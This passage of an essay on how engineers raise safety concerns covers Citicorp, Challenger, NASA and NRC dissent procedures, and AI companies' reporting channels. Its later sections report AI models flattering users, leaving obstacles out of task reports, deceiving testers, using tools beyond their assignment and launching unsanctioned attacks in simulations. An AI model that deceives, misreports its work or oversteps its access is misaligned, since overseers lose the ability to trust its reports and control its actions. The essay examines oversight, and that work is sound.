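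In 1978 LeMessurier took a call from a student, possibly Lee DeCarolis, then a first-year architecture student. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis recalls saying that a professor thought the columns were in the wrong place, and recalls knowing nothing about diagonal winds. The question was naive, but answering it took less than an hour. Another student, Diane Hartley, had calculated that diagonal winds increased the stress by 42%. Holland, in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*, reports that an engineer at LeMessurier's firm persuaded Hartley that the calculation was wrong. Nobody knows for certain which student prompted LeMessurier to look again.

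Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, gives LeMessurier's account of what followed. LeMessurier calculated that a diagonal wind would increase the force in half the braces by 40%. He had recently learned that the builders had bolted the brace joints instead of welding them as he had designed. (A manager at his firm told Kremer of discussing the change with LeMessurier beforehand.) The bolts had to resist the wind's pull minus the weight pressing each joint together, and that weight doesn't increase with the wind. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises by 40% to 140, they carry 65, which is the 160% increase LeMessurier found.

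LeMessurier's team had also classified the braces in a way that exempted their joints from a standard safety factor. Wind-tunnel experts in Canada then told him that vibration could increase the forces further. He concluded that a storm of a strength expected once in 16 years could bring down the tower, or once in 55 years if the tower's damper was working. The damper, a 400-ton concrete block that slid to reduce swaying, needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

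Holland reports that LeMessurier later said the tower had been certain to collapse before 2000. LeMessurier's figures imply a chance of about 75% without the damper and about 33% with it.

### The repair and the secrecy

LeMessurier finished these calculations at the end of July and told Citicorp on 2 August. From August to October, crews welded steel plates over more than 200 joints at night, starting with the most critical. Engineers arranged emergency generators for the damper and attached gauges to the frame, and forecasters sent wind predictions four times a day. City agencies and the Red Cross planned to evacuate the tower and its neighbourhood if a dangerous storm approached. Hurricane Ella headed for New York on 1 September but turned out to sea.

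Citicorp's press release said its engineers "have assured us that there is no danger" and presented the welding as a precaution. LeMessurier had supplied the cover story that new data suggested slightly higher wind speeds. The city's acting building commissioner repeated it, and a newspaper strike then ended most reporters' questions. According to Kremer, the secret evacuation plan covered 156 city blocks. LeMessurier later said that "white lies at this point are entirely moral", because the truth would have terrified people unnecessarily.

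NSPE's Board of Ethical Review disagreed. In Case 98-9, which closely resembles Citicorp, the Board called the engineer's prompt report to the client "ethical and commendable" but found it unethical for the engineer or the city's engineer to go along with the secrecy. NSPE's *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy* accepts that avoiding panic is a legitimate aim, and suggests a planned announcement with advice from public relations experts. The Board seems right, because office workers who knew about the danger could have stayed home on a windy day, and LeMessurier had no special expertise in predicting how frightened they would be.

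### The later wind studies

Engineers at NIST later questioned whether diagonal winds had been the greater danger. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) reports a computer analysis of a similar tower, using pressures recorded at 500 points on a wind-tunnel model. Diagonal winds put about a quarter less demand on the braces than winds hitting a face. NIST's article concludes that if the tower was safe in head-on winds, it was also safe in diagonal ones, whether its joints were bolted or welded, and the repair was unnecessary.

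Dat Duthinh, one of the engineers, then gained access to the original wind-tunnel data. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads*, Duthinh suggests that LeMessurier added together the full effects of wind on two adjacent faces, as if both were steady and always peaked at the same moment. These effects vary and do not always peak together, but computers in 1978 could not calculate the force in each brace from moment to moment. The original tests, which included the surrounding buildings, had also shown that head-on winds exerted a greater overturning force than diagonal winds. The manager who disputed LeMessurier's account of the bolts also told Kremer that LeMessurier had considered diagonal winds during the original design and concluded that they did not matter.

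These studies suggest that a collapse in diagonal wind was much less likely than LeMessurier thought, but they don't prove that the joints were safe. NIST's conclusion depends on the tower having been safe in head-on winds, and leaving out a safety factor would have weakened the joints in wind from any direction. Park and colleagues chose the sizes of the steel members in their model themselves, so they could not test the bolts in the real building. Duthinh also cites a current American standard under which designers apply 75% of each load when wind acts on two faces together. In a brace where the two effects add up, the total is still 150% of the effect on one face, so this rule alone does not show that the repair was unnecessary.

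ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), a review of a new book by Michael Greenburg, still repeats the old odds without mentioning the NIST work.

### Was it right to act on the calculation?

Hansson gives the example of an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of falling under a heavy load. The bridge holds, but most people would still say the decision was wrong, because the engineer had no way of knowing that it would hold. By the same reasoning, LeMessurier may have been right to repair a tower that would have stood anyway.

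The repair was well worth its cost on the figures available in 1978. The tower had cost $175 million. If a collapse was likely once in 55 years, the expected loss was about $3.2 million a year for the building alone, without counting deaths. The highest repair estimate, from the construction manager, was $8 million, so the repair would have paid for itself in under three years. If LeMessurier had given his own calculation only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the repair would still have paid for itself in about 25 years, well within the life of a skyscraper.

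LeMessurier could have had the calculation checked more thoroughly. Duthinh finds the mistake surprising because LeMessurier had consulted Alan Davenport, a Canadian wind expert who had developed methods for dealing with randomness in wind loads. Leslie Robertson, an engineer called in by the insurers' lawyers, told the first meeting that "if this is in fact the case, you have a very serious problem", without saying whether it was. But the hurricane season had begun, and welders could have fixed the worst joints while someone independently checked the calculation. Emptying the tower for months would have needed stronger evidence. Planning to evacuate if the forecast was bad was a reasonable compromise, although Robertson worried that a tornado might strike without warning.

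The secrecy also made the calculation harder to correct. LeMessurier's report on the episode and the wind-tunnel results stayed out of public view for decades, so other engineers could not check how he had combined the loads. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* says Greenburg found the main record among LeMessurier's papers at Harvard.

LeMessurier applied a very different threshold to someone else's building. Kremer reports that in the mid-1990s he told an audience at MIT that another important tower, about fifty storeys high, was "totally under-designed" and likely to collapse, but would not name it. If he believed this, he should at least have asked its owner to have the design reviewed.

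## How should the concern be raised inside the organisation?

An engineer with enough evidence to justify a review still has to persuade someone to order it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, tried to postpone a launch because of cold weather. They had data and reached the right meeting, and their managers at first agreed with them. By 11 p.m. the managers had reversed the recommendation to postpone. The shuttle Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

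### What Thiokol's engineers knew about cold

Each booster came in segments, and two rubber-like O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, gas could blow past it to the secondary ring. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the seal as having no reliable backup.

The worst such leak in a joint between segments came in January 1985, after record cold in Florida, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, suspected that cold rubber sprang back too slowly. A colleague, Arnold Thompson, tested this by squeezing an O-ring between two plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their account with Boisjoly, report that the ring kept contact with the plates at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. In a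 real booster, the secondary ring had little chance of sealing after a third of a second.

Some of the evidence weighed against a link between cold and leaks. Four motors fired on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F had not leaked, and a flight in October 1985 had leaks at 75°F.

In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Lund set up a task force. By October, Robert Ebeling, one of its supporters, had opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that other departments kept delaying the task force. NASA had decided to keep flying while Thiokol worked on a better seal.

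### The teleconference

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony from most of the people on the call the evening before the launch. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). Lund recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, because nobody had flown with colder ones. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed to the leak at 75°F.

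NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the boosters. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the day before a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

People disagreed about what the written temperature limit meant. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was at 55. McDonald thought this was absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool even after several hours in air at 100 below zero. "I don't think the spec really meant that," he testified. The booster met its specification under Mulloy's reading,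 and no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and one of them read out the reasons for launching. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

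Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. Lund told the commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later. Thiokol could not have proved this. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that several flights with leaking or damaged seals had come back safely, so nobody could have shown that a bad seal always fails. But Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and one Thiokol engineer thought the call was much like any other readiness review. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

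Escalation means taking a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. Here the concern went no further than Reinartz and Mulloy, who did not tell Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, about the argument. Mulloy's reason was that no launch rule had been violated and no waiver was needed, which was doubtful even under NASA's own rules. A formal launch constraint had been in place since July 1985 because of O-ring damage in a different joint, and Mulloy had waived it for each flight. The rules required him to report such constraints to Aldrich's level, but apparently nobody there knew of this one. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation, though he was speaking with hindsight.

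### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

That night, managers looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53 and 75°F. The commission later added the undamaged flights and found that three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had O-ring damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The commission drew its dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had compared the damaged and undamaged flights in this way.

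Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, blamed the engineers. He argued in *Visual Explanations* that one graph of damage against temperature for all the flights would have stopped the launch, and none of their 13 charts showed this. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received none of it. Robison and colleagues also say that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and counted all damage, although the engineers were worried specifically about gas getting past the primary ring, but they accept that the presentation could have been better.

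The reply shows that the engineers did not ignore data they had. A graph drawn that evening from air temperatures might have misled people, since the air had warmed to 64°F by the time of the worst cold-weather leak. But when a manager brought up the flight at 75°F, the engineers could have said that two temperatures out of 24 were too few to show that cold was harmless.

The choice of 53°F also weakened their case, because the ground tests had succeeded slightly below it. McDonald could see why NASA disputed that figure, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. An objection based on the 40-degree limit would have needed no theory about rubber, and the forecast of 26°F was well below it. Mulloy could still have said that the limit applied to the propellant, but then NASA would have had to produce evidence that the joints worked at 26°F. The coldest tests Mulloy cited were at 30°F,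 on an O-ring in a test device, not a real joint.

### What a usable concern contains

The engineer should first name the assumption in doubt, so that readers know which existing results they can no longer rely on. For Challenger, the assumption was that a cold O-ring would seal in time. The engineer should then explain who could be hurt and how, and give the evidence and its limits. McDonald later described the Thiokol data as "not totally conclusive" but going "in the wrong direction", far outside earlier experience. Such evidence is a good basis for asking for a delay, and it is better to state its limits in writing beforehand than to concede them under questioning.

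The engineer should next propose the test that would settle the matter with the least effort. Sometimes waiting is easier than any test, and in the first call that evening Thiokol's people had suggested launching at noon or later in the afternoon. Finally, the engineer should say what decision they want, from whom and by when. Ebeling had told other members of the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but when the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

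Engineers should put all of their concerns in writing. At five on the morning of the Challenger launch, William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, saw a signed fax from Thiokol recommending the launch. He had heard that some people at Thiokol had first advised against it, but he had no document from the engineers who still opposed it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of them there were.

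The testers who thought that OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off could have written a note like this one, in which the test results and the dates are invented:

> To the release lead, 22 April: I need a decision before the rollout on 24 April. We are assuming the new model is better for users because they liked it in the A/B test. I doubt this, because we now reward thumbs-up ratings in training and the A/B test relies partly on the same ratings. In 6 of my 20 test conversations, the new model praised a plan I had made dangerous on purpose, such as stopping a prescribed medicine. The current model did so once. I chose the prompts myself, so this doesn't tell us how common the problem is. If it is common, people who are unwell could act on the encouragement. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but I can't find a release test for it. Please ask someone else to write 40 prompts like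 mine and run them on both models, which should take a day. If the new model approves at least eight more of the plans than the current one, please hold the release until we know why. If we release without the test, please tell me who decided and on what grounds.

The tester asks for one day's work and states in the note what result would justify a delay, which prevents a later argument about whether the result was bad enough. The tester does not have to explain what went wrong in training or prove that the model is dangerous. The numbers are also reasonable. If the current model approves 10% of dangerous plans and the new one approves 40%, the test would trigger a delay about nine times in ten. If both approve 10%, it would do so less than once in a hundred times.

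Before sending the note, the tester should mention the problem to a colleague, who may know of a test that already covers it. If the release lead doesn't answer by the deadline, the tester can send the same note to the next person up, with one sentence added about what has happened since.

### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA wrote protection for dissent into its management rules after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. NASA (2013) traces that protection and its system of technical authorities to the findings of the Columbia investigation. The technical authorities are specialists in engineering, safety and health whose chains of command up to NASA's Administrator are separate from those of the managers who have to deliver a mission on time.

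A disagreement starts informally, with discussion and a written explanation. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides from the 2000s, gives examples of views that don't qualify to go further, such as "The other alternative is better" and "I can live with it". To escalate a disagreement, the dissenter must have a sound rationale, judge the issue important enough for higher managers to review, and specifically request that review.

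The technical authorities then guide the dissent through the process. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that when people in separate chains of authority disagree, the issue rises to the next level in each chain. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) says that an issue still unresolved there can keep rising, as far as the Administrator. An engineer in Boisjoly's position would therefore no longer depend on a project manager to pass on the objection.

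Someone worried about a system that meets its specification can use NASA's dissent process, because it does not require anyone to have broken a rule. The dissenter has to believe that a decision should change "for the good of NASA". The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) quotes guidance to read that phrase broadly, to include safety and mission success.

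### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for its staff. One is for objecting to a draft, and the other, the differing professional opinion, is for challenging a position the agency has already adopted. NRC (2023) sets out the second in detail:

1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with the managers concerned, unless circumstances prevent it.
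2. The employee fills in a form. It asks for the agency's position, what is wrong with it, how much it matters for safety, what could happen if nothing changes, and what the alternatives are.
3. A programme manager screens the form, normally within 10 business days, and may bring the two sides together to look for a quick solution.
4. If that fails, a panel of usually three experts reviews the case. The employee can suggest members, and one of the three should normally come from that list. The employee's superiors can't chair the panel, and people who helped form the disputed position should not sit on it if the agency can avoid it.
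5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates them and writes a report. The employee's motives and qualifications are not supposed to affect the review.
6. A senior manager decides and explains the decision to the employee, who can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

The fourth and fifth steps would have helped at Boeing, where the colleagues who answered the engineers' questions about MCAS also ended the discussion. The NRC's procedure was slow, though. Its goal was 135 business days, or about six months, with another 77 for an appeal, and the agency sometimes missed the 135-day target.

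In March 2026 the NRC cut the goal to between 11 and 21 business days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff assigned to a case will now work on nothing else, and that a new screening tool ranks each case by safety importance. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many past cases had not mattered much for safety and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. The agency had tried the new approach on two objections to drafts, taking an average of 7.5 business days.

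Two cases are too few to show that reviews will be as thorough as before. Screening by importance could also fail when an engineer objects that the agency has underestimated a hazard, because a tool that relies on the existing estimate would rank that objection low. The NRC should let the employee challenge the ranking before it decides how much work to put into reviewing the concern.

### How often does dissent succeed?

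Nobody seems to have published a success rate for the dissent procedures at NASA or the NRC. NASA says it has many examples of dissents that led to changes. But *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review for the NRC, found that NASA measured the performance of its process only through questions in staff surveys. The NRC's procedures are used about ten times a year or less, among thousands of decisions.

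The number of formal dissents is also hard to interpret. As Harrison notes, it can fall because colleagues are settling disagreements early or because people have stopped trusting the process. Managers and staff interviewed for the review largely agreed that the NRC should keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a fair reason to have them, but an engineer worried about a reactor wants to know whether using them can change a decision.

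*Stifling Dissent*, a report by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compares dissent channels at several agencies and finds few public success stories. It distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a dissent from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. The NRC's procedure is of the second kind. An engineer choosing between channels should prefer this kind, because leaders who are only made aware of a problem are free to ignore it.

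### What AI companies offer

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in 2024 and has an anonymous hotline for staff. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report possible breaches of that policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to board members if the report was about that executive. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders therefore could not examine the equivalent rules at Google DeepMind, Meta or the others. California has since required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

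The release process is probably the better place to start with a concern about a model that has passed every test, because a channel for reporting breaches is poorly suited to it. Meta's safety staff, for instance, objected to a product that the company's written standards allowed, so they had no breach to report. At OpenAI, an engineer can send a note to whoever approves the release and cite the company's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to act on testers' judgement.

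NASA and the NRC also offer a reviewer outside the project and a way to appeal an unsatisfactory answer. At a company with no such procedure, an engineer can still use the note to propose a reviewer who didn't work on the model and ask who would hear an appeal. These are modest requests, and if managers refuse them, the refusal is worth having in writing.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

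In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

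OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Like NASA's technical authorities, these assessors don't answer to the managers of a product. But a technical authority can take an objection up to the Administrator, while the assessors' influence seems to rest mainly on what they can publish, so delays matter a good deal. An accurate and complete report on a hazard may still come out after millions of people have started using the model. Redactions could also remove the detail other experts need to judge how serious a problem is, even if the company has a legitimate reason for each one.

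Employees might find an assessor easier to convince than a manager with a deadline. But they should first check that the concern falls within the assessor's scope and that their own confidentiality obligations allow them to discuss it.

### When an AI agent does the work

All these procedures start with a person noticing something, but AI agents now do much of the coding and testing at AI companies, and a person may see only an agent's summary of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous model. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

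An omission like this could invalidate the test in the note above. Suppose an agent is asked to run the 40 prompts but can't open the file containing the ten about medicine, and it reports that the new model did no worse than the old one without mentioning the file. The release lead would consider the matter settled, and the tester would have no reason to press it. Engineers should ask agents to list every check they could not complete, and should compare the number of results with the number of prompts. They should count the results from the program's own logs, because an agent that leaves the unopened file out of its report may also leave it out of the list.

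## Why do engineers stay silent, and what happens to those who speak?

A dissent procedure works only if people use it, and people tend to overestimate how readily they would. In 2012 psychologists published an experiment at VU University in Amsterdam that measured this overestimate. A stern experimenter told each of 149 students about an earlier sensory deprivation trial. All six subjects had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had ignored two who asked to stop. The experimenter now wanted to repeat the trial on students, and asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message urging fellow students to take part, without mentioning the harm.

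The experimenter then left the room for seven minutes. A mailbox and forms beside the computer let students anonymously report the experimenter to the university committee that was deciding whether to allow the trial. The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they and the average student would do.

| Response | What students predicted for themselves | What they predicted for the average student | What participants did |
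|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Only 14 people reported the experimenter, and nine of them had written the message first. Personality tests found no significant differences between those who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported, though with so few reporters the tests could have detected only large differences.

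The 9.4% figure is a poor estimate for engineers, who know their colleagues and their system far better than these students knew the experimenter, and who may have a career to lose. The students had also heard that the committee wanted feedback from people like them, so some may have left the reporting to others. But the gap between prediction and behaviour is wide enough to be a reason to doubt surveys that ask people what they would do. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) trace this line of research to the 1960s obedience experiments in which Stanley Milgram looked for conditions under which people comply while disagreeing aloud. An engineer can do the same by objecting in a meeting and then signing the approval.

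### What holds engineers back

Many software engineers who see an ethical problem in their work don't have the power to fix it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents. They let the engineers name their own concerns, which included military uses, privacy and advertising. Insecure personal circumstances and organisations' incentives limited what engineers could do. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns.

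Twenty-one interviews can show how concerns go unresolved but not how often, and people who agree to discuss ethics with a researcher may have more concerns than most. The finding about powerful engineers fits what happened at Meta, though, where the head of child safety policy and the global head of safety both objected to romantic chatbots and only partly succeeded. Widder and colleagues conclude that besides learning to spot ethical problems, people need help building the power, often collective, to resolve them.

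IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo that used a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. If people generally flatter themselves in such answers, as the Amsterdam students did, the true share who would keep quiet may be higher. The survey covered developers in general, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one of staff at the leading AI companies.

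In November 2016, five months after the meeting that closed the discussion of MCAS, Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House committee's report on the 737 MAX. Such fear can keep people quiet whether or not it is justified, and the survey doesn't show that Boeing punished anyone.

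Some reasons for silence have little to do with punishment. The Psychologist, summarising work by the management researcher Marcia Miceli and colleagues, notes that organisations concentrate on protecting people after they report. They could also teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence, discourage colleagues from dismissing concerns, and convince staff that speaking up can change something. Teaching people about evidence would help most with a system that has passed its tests, because an engineer who doubts an assumption has no failed test to point to and must guess whether the doubt justifies a report.

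### Does reading a code of ethics help?

Codes of ethics are supposed to settle some of that doubt. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US. Participants imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option.

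The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11, among students or professionals. Dropping the students who had barely looked at the background page did not change this.

The result is a little weaker than it sounds. Both groups had heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with nothing. Each group also had only about 50 professionals, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than roughly 25 percentage points. In the dilemma about responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 59% of the others. Chance could easily produce that gap, but so could a modest real effect. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect from a single reading, but it provides little evidence about engineers who discuss a code with colleagues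 for years.

One dilemma was based on the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write such software. So did 12 of the 44 students who didn't mention the scandal afterwards, but none of the 19 who did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. This is plausible, although the students who mentioned the scandal may already have cared more about ethics. Some Volkswagen engineers raised objections with their managers but did not report the matter to the authorities.

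### Leaving it to someone else

People can also stay silent when they all agree that somebody should speak. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose n colleagues know about a hazard. If at least one of them speaks up, each gets a benefit b, which can include the value they place on strangers' lives. Each person who speaks up loses c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

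Let q be the chance that any one of them stays silent. Someone who speaks gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, which makes silence worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same strategy and nobody can do better by changing it, the two options must be worth the same. That gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and the chance that nobody speaks is

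qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost is 30% of the benefit, the results are:

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 12 | 10% | 27% |

Larger groups are more likely to stay silent because each person relies more on the others to speak. As the group grows, the chance that nobody speaks approaches 30%, the ratio of cost to benefit.

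These results depend heavily on assuming that nobody coordinates. In this model, a person who knows that they alone are responsible for speaking will always speak, since b is larger than c. Naming one engineer to report on a hazard therefore removes the dilemma, as long as the others keep looking for hazards too. Colleagues can also agree on who will speak, or write together, which makes it harder to punish any one of them. If writing together cut c from 30% of b to 10%, the chance that none of twelve people speaks would fall from 27% to 8%.

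Some engineers also have more to lose by speaking up than others, although the model treats these losses as equal. Robbie Miller, who warned Uber's executives five days before the Tempe crash, was reportedly about to leave for another job, so he had less to lose than colleagues who were staying. Someone about to leave may be the natural person to put a shared concern in writing.

The model is too optimistic because it assumes that everyone recognises the hazard. In practice, an engineer may take colleagues' silence as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. The model also assumes that one person speaking up is enough, but several engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching Challenger and were overruled.

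### How often do employers retaliate?

Estimates of how many people face retaliation after reporting misconduct range from about a third to about four-fifths. In a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats or acts of reprisal. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit that surveys workers, found that 79% of American employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds revealed at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases where a named employee had exposed the fraud, that person alleged that they were fired, left under duress or had their duties significantly changed.

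The fraud figure is so high partly because of who is in the sample. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to become a named source in a scandal. Someone the company has already fired has a strong reason to go public, so retaliation can cause disclosure as well as result from it. The figure is therefore a reasonable warning to someone about to expose a major fraud by name, but a poor estimate of the risk of asking a colleague for another test.

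Surveys of ordinary workers reach people whose reports never became news, but the results depend on what each person counts as retaliation. Some may count a manager's coldness, while others count only dismissal. Workers also can't always tell why they missed a promotion, so some will wrongly blame retaliation and others will fail to notice it. Including anonymous reporters lowers the reported rate, because an employer can't easily punish someone it hasn't identified. A rise in reported retaliation from 44% to 79% in three years is hard to explain by employers' behaviour alone.

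None of these figures covers engineers who question a system that meets its specification, and their risk could be higher or lower. These engineers accuse nobody of breaking a rule, so a manager has less reason to feel threatened, but they also have no violation to point to if the manager decides they are being difficult. The engineer in NSPE's Case 09-1, who argued against cutting tests on intensive care software, was left only with the impression that speaking up had hurt their prospects, and a survey might or might not count that.

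Outside attention can also change what happens to engineers who speak. Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly both told the Rogers Commission about the argument before the Challenger launch. Thiokol demoted McDonald, then put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint after members of Congress objected. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on sick leave and left the company.

### Concerns that managers acted on

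Famous cases make speaking up look more futile than it is. Suppose that engineers raise 100 concerns about real hazards, and managers fix 80 of them. The other 20 cause accidents, and investigators find an ignored warning behind each one. Anyone who learns about engineering from accident reports will see 20 warnings, all of them ignored, although managers acted on four out of five. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportion.)

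Even a dramatic success can stay hidden. The public did not learn the full story of the Citicorp repairs until 1995, 17 years after the work.

The best documented recent example is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model did not follow instructions closely enough, and it tried to hide what it had or had not done on a task. It also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission.

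OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception, and the company said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

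So the researchers did not have to argue against good test results, as the testers of the GPT-4o update would have had to in 2025. The scores supported the researchers' concerns, though the published accounts don't make clear which came first. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised that deception would block a release, and it seems to have kept that promise here even though some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models. An engineer who gets a new test added to the release criteria may therefore achieve more than one who wins a single argument, because the test will also apply to the next model.

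Jasper Jackson doubts that OpenAI withheld its model as a publicity stunt, because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Some people will suspect a stunt anyway, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks it negligent to let any private company make it, given the financial incentive to have the best model on the market.

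Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra temporarily kept a more deceptive model from the public, but it also left GPT-6 Astra on sale without addressing that model's risks. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models, though it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. OpenAI said it would keep building on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model while it worked on the safety failings.

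OpenAI's other recent delays had more to do with formal thresholds and irreversible releases. In August 2026 the company told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than four weeks later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. In July 2025 the company had postponed a model with publicly downloadable weights. Altman explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

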